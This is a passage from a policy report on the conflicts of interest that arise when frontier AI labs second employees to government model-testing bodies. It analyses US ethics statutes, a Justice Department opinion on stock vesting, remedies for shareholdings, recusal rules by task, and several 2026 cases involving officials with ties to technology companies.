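The statute exempts special government employees and anyone who serves the government without pay, according to the text published by Justia. A company may therefore pay the whole salary of an unpaid official, but it may not top up the salary of an ordinary paid employee. Another exception, in the text on GovInfo, lets companies keep paying staff they assign to agencies under chapter 37 of title 5. That chapter set up an exchange for information technology specialists, but the authority to start new assignments under it appears to have lapsed years ago.

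Neither exception covers someone who takes leave from a lab, draws a full government salary and is still due company shares. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares that "vest", or pass to the employee in instalments, while the person is still employed. An engineer on leave is still employed, so the shares keep vesting, and until March 2026 it was unclear whether receiving them on top of a government salary was a crime.

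### The Justice Department's opinion of March 2026

In January 2026 OPM asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, whether Tech Force recruits could keep the unvested RSUs their companies had already awarded them. The Office answered yes orally on 4 February and gave its reasons on 3 March in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026).

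OPM asked the Office to consider a hypothetical "Company A", a large, listed technology company with a diversified business and contracts with several agencies. In December 2024, before anyone had discussed government service, Company A awarded an employee RSUs that vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years, on the sole condition that the employee stays with the company. In January 2026 the employee took unpaid leave and began a 12-month job at one of the agencies. Company A had nominated the employee for the Tech Force but had not steered them towards that agency.

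OPM described two possible leave policies at Company A. Under the first, the company grants leave for medical, parental and personal reasons, and for other reasons at its discretion. The second also offers unpaid "civic leave" to people who serve in government or other public roles. To qualify, an employee needs two years at the company and a strong performance record. During civic leave, health insurance continues for up to 13 months, but the company pauses its pension contributions and access to its share-purchase plan. RSUs continue to vest under either policy.

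OPM accepted that this met the first three elements of the offence, so the opinion turns on whether the shares are compensation *for government work*. The Office's test is whether there is "an intentional, direct link" between the outside payment and the government service. It weighs six factors:

1. **Dealings between the agency and the company.** Company A's contract would be a problem if it made up a large part of a small agency's spending or of the company's own revenue. The Office thought neither was likely. It added that a company with unusually strong ties to an agency might be wise to refuse leave to work there, although the law would not require this if the agency had proper recusal rules.

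2. **The employee's power to help the company.** Recruits would work at GS-14 level on discrete technology projects and would not make policy. They would also stand aside from matters affecting their company's finances. The Office thought that this largely removed the concern, and that it also made the company's dealings with the agency less important.

3. **The company's stated intent.** Partner companies would confirm that they did not mean to pay for government service. The Office gave this little weight, since no company is likely to admit the opposite. It also accepted that a company could offer civic leave for legitimate reasons, such as its reputation, its employees' skills and staff morale.

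4. **Signs of another motive.** RSUs reward past work and encourage people to stay, which are ordinary business reasons for granting them. The Office drew on its 1976 advice about White House Fellows, who spend a year in government. A company could count that year towards a fellow's seniority, and so towards longer holidays in future, but could not hand over weeks of paid holiday as though the fellow had earned them that year. The Office placed RSU vesting on the permitted side while admitting that it was a closer question.

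5. **Treatment of staff who take leave for other reasons.** The best evidence is that the company has given people leave on the same terms to do other jobs, such as teaching or helping a start-up. Medical and parental leave count for less, partly because the law often requires them. Any benefit that only government recruits receive is suspect, and the Office warned that the 13 months of health insurance could be one.

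6. **The basis of the payment.** Company A had fixed the number of units, the terms and the dates in December 2024. The employee would receive the same shares at the same time whether or not they joined the government.

The Office was stricter about decisions a company makes once it knows someone is going into government. Granting new RSUs during the secondment could be illegal, and so could making a discretionary award shortly before or after a nomination. It advised OPM to make sure that companies make any discretionary awards before nominating people. The Office did not object to companies having discretion over the leave itself, because the vesting then follows automatically. It had reasoned the same way in 2022 about a Stanford academic who kept a subsidised mortgage while on leave in government.

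The Office concluded that vesting during Tech Force service generally would not violate section 209. A company does not need a civic-leave policy if it already has a record of granting leave for other professional work. But the Office ruled only on the arrangement as OPM described it, and the facts of an individual case could still make the vesting illegal.

### What this means for frontier labs

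A placement at CAISI would differ importantly from OPM's example. CAISI's main business is testing the labs' models, so a lab would have a substantial pattern of dealings with it even without a contract. Even if an evaluator does not make policy, their findings can affect what a lab releases and when. Avoiding conflicts of interest would therefore depend mostly on recusal. The Office did not consider whether recusal would be practical, because OPM had told it to assume it would be.

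The Office also declined to consider the more elaborate packages of senior executives and the RSUs of start-ups, which may use shares to save on salaries and have less settled policies. It therefore matters whether a lab is listed. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, not counting shares still to be issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI had ruled out listing in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). As of 1 December 2026, its listing was expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

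OpenAI is not an ordinary start-up, but its staff cannot rely on the opinion as confidently as employees of Microsoft or Google can. Even Anthropic is not much like Company A. Most government decisions about AI affect only part of a diversified company, whereas Anthropic's business is its Claude models, so its staff would have to recuse themselves far more often.

The terms of the shares can differ too. The shares in OPM's example depended only on continued employment. Most of Anthropic's RSUs required four years' service and depended on the stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. An Anthropic employee seconded in the summer of 2026, before the listing, would have had a large personal interest in it, and a bad test result might have delayed it. An OpenAI employee could be in a similar position in 2027.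 Many lab employees have stock options instead, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The Office said that options that vest purely with time would not be materially different from RSUs.

Labs may also be too young to have the record of granting leave that the Office looked for. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. A civic-leave policy that required two years' service would have excluded more than four-fifths of those 5,300. A lab that wants to second people to the US government should first write a general leave policy and let staff use it on the same terms for jobs at universities and non-profits.

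### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, but the schedule is the one in the opinion. In December 2024 a lab awards an engineer RSUs worth $900,000, which vest in 12 quarterly instalments of $75,000. The engineer goes on leave for all of 2026 to work for a federal agency. For simplicity, the share price stays the same until the engineer starts.

Four instalments vest in 2025, so eight, worth $600,000, remain when the engineer joins the agency. Four of those, worth $300,000, vest during the year in government, and the other four vest after the engineer returns. Even if the government paid about $195,000, the top of the reported Tech Force salary range, the engineer would receive about one and a half times as much from the lab.

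If the share price then rises or falls by 10%, the value of the opening unvested holding changes by $60,000, or nearly a third of the salary. If the engineer also kept the shares that vested in 2025, the change would be $90,000. Real movements can be much larger. Anthropic set its offer price at $83 one evening, and the shares opened the next day at $111.50, which was 34% higher. A rise of that size would add about $206,000 to the engineer's unvested holding, more than the government pays for the year.

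Vesting also depends on continued employment, so the lab could cancel any unvested shares by dismissing the engineer. Someone with $600,000 to lose has a reason not to annoy the lab, for example by recommending a stricter testing regime, even if the share price never moves. The secondment agreement should therefore bar the lab from dismissing a secondee because of their government work.

The invented engineer is not especially rich by Anthropic's standards, and real holdings may be far bigger. Anthropic's unvested options had a paper value of about $48 billion at the end of June 2026, based on totals reported by IBTimes UK. Split equally among all 5,300 employees, that would be about $9 million each, though the true distribution is surely very uneven, with early employees holding much more than recent ones.

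### The objections and OPM's case

The harshest criticism came from Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House and one of three critics interviewed for Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*. He was more worried about section 208, the law on financial interests, than about section 209. He said that in the Bush administration, someone who advised on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go", and that he would not have wanted an ethics lawyer to have to "babysit" them.

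Michael Fallings, managing partner of a law firm, asked which employer the recruits would be more loyal to. He expected some ethical problems to emerge only after they started. Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, objected that the government had pushed out thousands of its own technologists and was replacing them with people who might still be "beholden" to a company. She said that if the government wanted these people, they should leave their company jobs and join it.

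OPM argues that very few of them would. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, wrote that nearly everyone the government might recruit from the private sector for such programmes has substantial deferred pay. He called forfeiting it "unworkable" and said restructuring it would be complex. He also thought it common sense that shares awarded for earlier work, vesting on their original terms, are not payment for government service. In 1961, President Kennedy had already warned that ethics laws could create needless obstacles to hiring qualified people.

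Kupor told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that some risk of conflicts of interest was worth taking for the benefits, as long as OPM could contain it. For example, OPM would not let a recruit from the private sector make procurement decisions.

Kupor's argument on section 209 is reasonable, but it depends on the employee having already earned the shares. An employee who resigns normally loses unvested RSUs, so the award must be partly a payment for staying. In the invented example, the engineer receives $300,000 in a year of doing no work for the lab. That still doesn't look like a payment for government work, since the engineer would get the same amount on any other kind of leave. But the Office understandably found this a closer question than holiday entitlement.

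The opinion does not address Painter's objection, which is about the conflicts that OPM asked the Office to set aside. Kupor's promise about procurement does not resolve it either, at least for a testing body, because an evaluator can affect a lab's share price without buying anything, by finding or failing to find a dangerous capability.

The Office had in mind someone young and relatively inexperienced, on a standard pay package, but an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the ruling would probably matter mainly for the 100 or more managers whom partner companies were lending. Managers are likely to have larger and less standard share awards, and more influence over what an agency does, so each of them needs an individual check.

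Forfeiture isn't always as unworkable as Kupor suggested. AISI has hired from several labs at a fraction of lab pay. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Coxon resigned because he thought the technology was dangerous, so he is a poor guide to what most engineers would do. But a testing body can hire people that committed outright, as Brown would prefer. OPM's argument applies to those who would serve only if it cost them little, and a testing body should find out whether it needs them before accepting the risk.

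### Remedies for shareholdings

**Divestment** means selling the shares, as Ian Hogarth did with some of his AI investments when he chaired the UK's taskforce. It works well for vested shares that the owner is free to sell, but does nothing about unvested RSUs, which the employee does not own yet.

Selling can also take months. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company's first results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use a trading plan that sets the number of shares, price and date in advance, and many must wait 60 days before their first sale under the plan. Some restrictions last up to 180 days from the listing. An employee who agreed in December 2026 to join CAISI might not be able to sell everything until about May 2027.

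Staff at an unlisted lab usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale before they can sell their shares. When Anthropic arranged one in April 2026, sellers received $25.91 a share, less than a third of the November offer price. Someone who sold all their shares in April to enter government would have given up a large gain.

**Forfeiture** means giving up the unvested shares. It removes the whole interest and needs no valuation or trustee. The engineer in the example would lose $600,000 by resigning. A letter from OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee that their units in the company that held staff equity would stop vesting on their last day. A milder version cancels only the instalments due during the secondment, which would cost the engineer $300,000 but leave them with a stake in the lab. The lab must not promise to replace the lost shares later, since the Office has repeatedly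 declined to approve discretionary stock grants to people in government.

**A frozen cash value** would turn the unvested shares into fixed sums. On the day before the secondment, the lab would convert the engineer's eight remaining instalments into eight payments of $75,000 on the original dates. The engineer would keep the $600,000 but would have no reason to care about the share price, only about whether the lab could pay. The engineer would miss out on any later rise in the price. To make manipulation harder, the agreement could use an average price over several weeks. An unlisted lab could use the price from its latest share sale.

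A cash freeze raises a legal problem in the US. The Office approved shares that vest on their original terms, but a cash freeze would change the terms because the employee was entering government. However, in the closest precedent, from 2002, the Office approved an agreement to speed up the vesting of a federal employee's stock, partly because the company had made similar agreements with former employees who were getting divorced or had to comply with accounting rules. A lab that wants to use a cash freeze should therefore offer it to anyone who takes leave for a job with a similar conflict, and the agency should ask for a legal opinion first. A British host would not have this problem, because the UK already allows companies to pay the people they second.

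**A blind trust** hands the shares to a trustee, who manages them without telling the owner what happens to them. It suits a politician with a broad portfolio better than a lab employee with one large holding, because the employee knows what went into the trust and keeps a financial interest in the lab until the trustee sells. Unvested RSUs usually can't go into a trust.

For the engineer in the example, the options compare as follows, assuming that the share price stays flat except in the third column.

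| Arrangement | Shares or cash from the lab in 2026 | Effect of a 10% price fall on the opening unvested award | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesting continues | $300,000 | Loss of $60,000 | The engineer keeps a stake in the lab |
| Sale of vested shares | $300,000 | Loss of $60,000 | Unvested shares remain; sales may take months |
| Forfeiture of all unvested shares | Nothing | None | The engineer gives up $600,000 |
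| Frozen cash value | $300,000 | None | Needs the lab's consent and, in the US, legal approval |
| Blind trust | $300,000 | Loss of $60,000 | Unvested shares usually cannot enter the trust |

Combining a cash freeze with the sale of vested shares looks like the best compromise for a testing body. The secondee loses much less than under forfeiture and no longer has a stake in the lab's share price, but still depends on the lab for money. The host should propose this before the lab nominates anyone, so that the lab can set the terms without knowing who will benefit. If the lab refuses and the candidate will not forfeit, the host should not assign them to evaluations that could affect the lab's share price.

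## Screening for conflicts of interest and deciding recusals

Selling a secondee's shares or freezing their value deals with only one tie to the lab. The secondee may also want their old job back, feel loyal to former colleagues and share the lab's beliefs about how dangerous AI is. The host screens for these ties, ideally before it makes an offer. The host can then decide which tasks the secondee must stay out of, which is called recusal.

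### Four ties to a lab

Financial ties are the easiest to deal with because they leave records. A secondee can list their shares, options, salary and pension, and the host can check the list against the lab's award letters. American law concentrates on these ties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government*, federal conflict rules mostly concern an official's current assets and relationships and have only limited provisions on past jobs.

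In an ordinary secondment, the wish to return is easy to see because the agreement provides for it. It is harder to tell when someone who has resigned from a lab hopes to go back, or when a secondee would rather join a rival. The federal standards of conduct, published on eCFR, require employees to stay out of matters that would directly affect a company once they start "seeking employment" there. Any reply to a recruiter other than a refusal counts, and so does sending an unsolicited résumé, which counts for two months even if nobody answers. Telling a company that they can't discuss a job until their current project ends also counts, because it only postpones the conversation. A general profile on a networking site does not count, and neither does a hope that the employee never mentions to anyone.

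Disclosure can only partly reveal loyalty to colleagues. The American rules on impartiality cover members of the household, close relatives, the employers of a spouse, parent or child, and any organisation the employee worked for in the past year. They don't list friends, but one of the official examples is close to a seconded evaluator's situation. A Defense Department employee leads the office testing a new jet engine, and their lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The employee could reasonably conclude that they should step aside. Someone who has spent four years at a lab may have several friends like that. The host can't sensibly ask for a list of every friend, but it should ask about close friends who work on the models it tests.

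Recusal is not a suitable remedy for shared beliefs about AI risk. The American rules include a note that they are not meant to keep employees out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. Recusal also would not help, because someone who thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone, or that such fears are silly, will take that belief to every lab's models. Selling shares would not change the belief either. The host can manage beliefs only by how it organises the work, for example by setting the threshold for a dangerous result before testing starts and by putting people who disagree on the same team.

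Under the American rules, an employee's reputation for honesty is also irrelevant to whether they should step aside for lack of impartiality, though secondees and their managers are likely to cite it. The rule helps everyone, because an ethics official can tell a secondee to stay out of a test without suggesting that they would cheat.

### How section 208 works

The main American law on conflicts of interest, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for federal employees, including special government employees, to take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. The regulations add that the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on that interest.

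A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small and identifiable class of them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) counts a regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies as a particular matter, but not a safety rule for every employer in the country. It also excludes a broad health reform, but counts a section of that reform that limits drug prices, because the section focuses on pharmaceutical companies. A decision that affects all frontier labs would probably be a particular matter even if it named none of them, because they are a much smaller class than meat packers.

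Taking part includes recommending, investigating, giving advice and supervising someone who does the work. A single act can be enough if it comes at a critical step. Peripheral help does not count. In another official example, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating may still tell the investigators whether they have room to hire more staff. A seconded evaluator who suggests a line of attack in a chat channel, or reviews a colleague's test code, is much closer to the substance. A recusal should therefore cover chat channels and test code as well as formal meetings.

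An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the matter and the financial interest, and predictable if the possibility is real rather than speculative. The amount of money is irrelevant. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, treats the interests of a company and its shareholders as the same. FEDweek reported that the office told ethics officials that shareholders must stay out of a particular matter affecting their company even if the share price probably won't change. A secondee therefore can't avoid recusal by arguing that one evaluation is too small to move the shares of a trillion-dollar company.

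The rule on imputed interests is the part of the law that matters most for secondments. An employee must treat certain others' financial interests as their own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer and any organisation with which they have an arrangement about a future job. While a secondee is still employed by a lab or has a promise of a job there, everything the lab stands to gain or lose counts as theirs. Remedies for shareholdings, even selling every share, therefore reduce the temptation to favour the lab but don't lift the legal bar on testing its model, which remains until the secondee has left the lab for good.

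A person on unpaid leave probably still counts as an employee, since the regulations contain a special exemption for people on leave from universities that would hardly be necessary otherwise. Even if leave did end that status, the promise of a job afterward is an arrangement about future employment.

Section 208 also covers a spouse's financial interests. In one official example, a Food and Drug Administration employee's spouse works for a company seeking approval for an artificial limb. Section 208 does not apply because the spouse owns no stock and the approval would not affect the spouse's salary or job, but the impartiality rules still apply. A spouse at a frontier lab would very likely own shares, and the evaluator would then have to stay out of all of that lab's tests.

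### Exemptions, waivers and forced sales

Small shareholdings are exempt if the stock is publicly traded. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) also sets it at $15,000. The Code's *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2021) defines publicly traded stock as stock registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and listed on an exchange. Anthropic's shares have met that definition since November 2026. At the offer price of $83, an employee could hold up to 180 of them under the exemption. OpenAI's shares do not qualify at any value until the company lists.

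This exemption may help a former employee who kept a few shares, but it does not help a secondee, because it covers stock and not employment.

Academics have a more useful exemption. Someone on leave from a university may work on a matter that affects universities in general, as long as it has no special effect on their own. For example, a professor on leave may help write new rules for all of the Defense Department's research grants, but may not help design a grant programme for jet propulsion research if their university is one of only two or three likely to win the money. People on leave from companies have no matching exemption, and frontier labs are so few that most decisions about them would resemble the jet propulsion case.

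Company employees get a limited exemption if they serve as special government employees on a formal advisory committee. The official example is a chemist at a large pharmaceutical company who helps write standards for AIDS vaccine trials while her employer is developing such a vaccine. Her job does not disqualify her, because the standards affect the company only as one of a class. The exemption does not cover stock in the employer, so an engineer with $20,000 of that stock could not rely on it, and most lab employees hold far more.

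An agency can also grant a waiver. The employee must first disclose the interest in full. Before the work starts, the official responsible for the appointment must then decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the employee's service. It is hard to see how an official could honestly write this about a lab's interest in the test of its own newest model. The standard is looser for advisory committee members, for whom the official only has to certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone may request a copy of either kind of waiver, so it may be reported in the press, although the agency can withhold some of the details.

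An agency can also forbid an employee from holding a financial interest if recusal would keep the employee out of work that is central to the job, or if nobody else could readily do that work. The rules give the example of an Air Force employee who owns $33,778 of stock in an aircraft engine manufacturer and is being considered for a post developing a new fighter. The Air Force can require the employee to sell the stock before taking the job. The agency normally has to allow a reasonable period for the sale, up to 90 days. Some of the restrictions on selling after Anthropic's listing last longer than that, though the agency can allow more time in cases of unusual hardship.

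An outside job also counts as a financial interest for this purpose, so CAISI could tell a lab employee to resign before joining. The person would then be an ordinary hire.

### Four tasks

A secondee's conflict of interest depends heavily on what the host asks them to do. Quite different problems arise when they test their home lab's model, test a rival's, design a test for every lab, or build neutral tools.

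**Testing the home lab's model** is the clearest case for recusal, because the matter concerns one company, the secondee's employer. The secondee should have no part in such a test, and the host should not consider a waiver. The best argument for allowing it is that CAISI's tests are voluntary and the lab decides what to do about the results, so the effect on the lab is indirect. That argument weakened in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their offensive cyber capabilities, then lifted them after about two weeks. According to *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is the company's account of what the researchers thought, and it does not prove that the tests led the department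 to lift the controls. But when one department both tests a model and decides whether the company can export it, a tester's findings can clearly affect the company's income.

**Testing a rival's model** is less restricted under section 208. In the closest official example on eCFR, a National Library of Medicine employee who owns most of a computer company with their spouse joins a panel choosing a new library search system. The employee must step aside if their company bids, but may stay if a competitor bids and their company does not, because any effect on their company would be "at most indirect and speculative". By the same reasoning, an OpenAI secondee could probably test an Anthropic model without breaking the criminal law.

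The reasoning is less convincing for frontier AI than for library computers. Only a handful of companies make the most capable models, and many customers could switch between them. If a bad result delays a rival's release, some customers may choose the home lab instead. Suppose this raised the home lab's value by 1%. The engineer in the earlier example, with $600,000 of unvested shares, would gain $6,000, a tenth of what the engineer would lose if a bad result for the home lab cut its share price by 10%. But a lab worth $1.1 trillion would gain $11 billion, and the secondee still depends on that lab for a career.

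An alarming discovery about a rival's model could also hurt the home lab, by bringing stricter rules for all AI companies or frightening customers away from AI in general. This uncertainty is a fair reason not to make such work a crime, but it doesn't justify a testing body ignoring the problem, since an outsider who learns that an OpenAI employee wrote the critical report on Anthropic's model will not work out which way the incentives ran.

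The impartiality rules give an American agency grounds to be stricter. In one example, an employee of the agency that manages federal buildings is trying to buy a restaurant from a developer who has also offered office space to the government. A reasonable person would question the employee's impartiality in judging the developer's offer or a competitor's. Supervisors may also decide not to assign work because of how the assignment would look.

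Having secondees test a rival's model is less risky than having them test their own lab's. A secondee who wants the home lab's model to pass can search less thoroughly, and it is hard to tell a poor search from a model with no faults. Wanting a rival's model to fail gives a secondee a reason to search harder, and a permanent colleague can check any weakness they find by repeating the attack. The risk is that bias will affect later decisions about how serious the weakness is and how to describe it. A host could therefore let secondees look for faults in a rival's model but leave the planning, judgement and report to permanent staff. The rival would have to agree, since a competitor's employee would be examining its unreleased product.

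**Designing a test for every lab** is the hardest task to classify. The test isn't about a single company, but it affects a small and identifiable class that includes the secondee's employer. It is therefore probably a particular matter, which leaves the question of whether it affects the employer directly. A test that decides whether a model can be exported would have a large effect, while a research benchmark that nobody uses to make decisions would have little. The design can also favour a lab unintentionally. An engineer who knows that their employer's model is weak at long cyber attacks and strong at short ones might honestly believe that short ones are the better measure.

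A secondee can still contribute by proposing tasks and explaining how labs run similar tests. Permanent staff should choose which tasks to use and set the thresholds, and the host should keep a record of who proposed what. In the US, a formal advisory committee may be a safer way to get this kind of help, as long as the lab's employee holds little or no stock in the lab.

**Building neutral tools**, such as software that schedules tests and stores the results, is normally safe because any benefit to the home lab is remote and colleagues can inspect the code. But seemingly neutral software can make one company's models look more capable than another's if it controls how a model uses a computer or remembers earlier steps. Someone without a lab tie should review any code that affects how models perform or how the host scores them.

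| Task | Position under section 208 | Sensible rule for a testing body |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the home lab's model | Illegal without a waiver | Complete recusal and no waiver |
| Testing a rival's model | Probably legal if the home lab is not a party | Secondee may look for faults if the rival agrees; permanent staff plan, judge and report |
| Designing a test for every lab | Uncertain; depends on how the government uses the results | Secondee proposes; permanent staff choose tasks and set thresholds |
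| Building neutral tools | Normally legal | Allowed, with a review of code that could affect results |

The second column is an interpretation of general rules that were not written with AI evaluation in mind, so an American host should get written advice from its ethics office before relying on it.

### A team of ten

The choice of rule greatly affects how many people can work on a test. Imagine a team of ten evaluators, with six permanent staff who have no ties to a lab and one secondee each from labs A, B, C and D.

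If secondees stand aside only from tests of their own lab's models, nine people can work on each of the four labs' models, and all ten can work on a fifth lab's. However, three of the nine people testing lab A's model then work for its competitors. If secondees stand aside from every test of a particular lab's model, six people remain for every model, a third fewer than under the first rule for each of the four labs' models.

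The stricter rule also changes what the secondments are for. The host would have had those six people anyway, so the four secondees add nothing to the testing of any particular model. They can still build tools, train colleagues and help with general methods, which may be quite valuable. But a host that wanted more people to test the next big release would do better to hire one extra permanent evaluator than to borrow four people who can't work on that model.

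Recusals can cause a worse shortage of specialists than the total headcount shows. Suppose only two of the ten know how to test a model's biological safeguards, and they are the secondees from A and B. Under own-lab recusal, one specialist is available for A's model, one for B's and two for everyone else's. Under the stricter rule, none is available for any model. The host should therefore work out the effect of recusals separately for each skill, and have at least one permanent employee who can do each kind of test.

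The compromise for rivals' models keeps much of the benefit. The six permanent staff plan and judge every test, and up to three secondees help look for faults if the lab concerned consents. Because the lab may refuse, the host should set deadlines that six people can meet.

### Hogarth's agreement and EPSRC's rules

The fullest published British example from AI testing is Ian Hogarth's agreement with the top civil servant at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It took effect when he became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, according to the department's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025).

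Four of his investments, in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, fell directly within the taskforce's work. He sold his holdings in the first three, along with his stake in Faculty, which the department did not consider within scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares. The sales were priced at the holdings' value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than at the time of sale, so he could not profit from anything that happened to the companies while he was in office, including anything he did himself. Because Anthropic's value has risen since, this may have cost him a great deal.

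Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share non-public information with his outside businesses. He remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope.

The fixed price is the best part of the arrangement, because it addresses the conflict of interest that remains between an appointment and a sale. The chair's continuing job at Plural is the weakest part. If he learns at AISI which safeguards work and which labs are struggling, he will still know it when Plural discusses a company just outside AISI's scope, and the public has to trust him to notice the boundary. Still, the department published enough for outsiders to see what he had owned, sold and promised. It published nothing comparable for the secondees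 from the Tony Blair Institute and Faculty.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which distributes public research money, has the more useful model for ordinary secondments. It borrows senior people from universities that may apply for its grants, so it can't avoid conflicts. Instead, the rules that EPSRC last updated in May 2026 become stricter as the work gets closer to the money:

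- In high-level discussions, such as how to present AI in a bid for government funding, executive secondees only need an up-to-date declaration of interests.
- When the council develops its strategy for a particular field, they may contribute their expertise. They may not take part in formal decisions that would benefit, or seem to benefit, themselves, their institutions or their collaborators.
- When the council designs and awards grants in their own area, it separates them from the decision and from any influence over it. They may still check whether the wording of a funding document is clear.

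All secondees make an annual declaration and promise not to use confidential information in their other job. Meeting minutes record any declared interest and what the council did about it.

A testing body could easily adapt the three levels, applying the lightest rules to general priorities, the middle ones to shared test design and the strictest to tests of particular models. Some work would have to move up a level, because a discussion that is safely general when it affects a hundred universities may be quite specific when it affects only five labs. The host should also ask for a new declaration at the start of every evaluation, because an annual one is too infrequent for someone whose shares vest every three months and whose team may start testing a different company's model next week.

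### Clifford, Kupor and Burns

In three disputes in 2026, someone had to decide whether an official's ties to a technology company were compatible with a public job. None of the people involved was a secondee.

Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, when he accepted a senior international role at Anthropic. He intended to remain as chair. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that this was "a clear conflict of interest", since much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. In the letter, the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment the government had made, how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic,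 and whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to resolve.

Clifford announced his resignation three days later, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. At the government's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November, with what he called appropriate safeguards, while it looked for a successor (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). Onwurah welcomed the decision but still wanted to know how the situation had arisen.

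Nobody showed that Clifford had favoured Anthropic or passed it anything. The problem was his position as chair. He oversaw the whole organisation and would have learned about promising research from many sources, so he could not have avoided the conflict by staying away from a particular set of files. Under the American rule on forced sales, recusal is not enough when it would remove the person from the central work of the job, which is a reasonable answer to Onwurah's last question. The government should have asked whether recusal would be enough before Clifford accepted the second role, and before a member of parliament raised it.

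In December 2025 Scott Kupor, OPM's director, named the trading company Robinhood among the partners in the Tech Force. In June 2026 he reported selling Robinhood stock worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked OPM's inspector general in August to investigate whether he had broken section 208 or the rules on impartiality. CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor's financial conflicts of interest* (2026) is only an allegation, and it leaves open whether he helped to select Robinhood and what ethics officials had told him.

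OPM replied that the ethics review during his confirmation had not required him to sell, because OPM had no financial relationship with Robinhood. That may well have been right at the time, but his ethics agreement dates from April 2025, eight months before the Tech Force began, so the review could hardly have considered a partnership in that programme. The agreement did include a reminder of his general duty to stay out of matters affecting companies in which he had an interest.

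It is much less certain that the partnership could have affected Robinhood directly enough to break the law. The company was one of about 25 partners, and a mention by an official is worth less than a contract, but a company can benefit from a government programme without being paid. If the official did miss a conflict of his own, that would weaken his public assurance that the Tech Force had dealt with its conflicts. Whatever the inspector general decides, the dates show why a host should repeat its conflict check whenever someone's duties change.

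Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic when the Commerce Department picked him to lead CAISI in April 2026. The department then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. According to some press accounts, Burns had already started the job and the White House removed him after four days. But in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*, Mitchell (2026) cites unnamed sources who said he was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else. Her article originally reported that he would leave CAISI, and a note at the end records the change.

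The department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, without mentioning a conflict of interest. Mitchell pointed out that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. The administration may have rejected Burns because of where he had worked, but the public evidence for this is mostly that the decision came during the dispute.

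If the worry was a conflict of interest, the ordinary rules already had a remedy. For one year after resigning from an employer, a new official whose impartiality is in doubt because of that job stays out of matters in which the employer is a party, unless the agency authorises them to take part. The agency weighs how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the official would have and how hard it would be to reassign the work. In the official example, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission may have to stay out of an insider-trading investigation of the brokerage where they used to work, but the agency might let them review one of the brokerage's routine filings.

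The recusal period is two years if the former employer made a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning about the government job. Any remaining Anthropic shares would have been a separate problem under section 208.

Recusal from work involving Anthropic would have handicapped a director, since the company is one of CAISI's most important partners. A deputy without a tie to Anthropic could have supervised tests of its models for a year and reported to the head of NIST. This arrangement would have been inconvenient, but not obviously worse than what happened. Fall resigned after about three months, so CAISI had gone through two choices of leader by late July.

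### Two opposite errors

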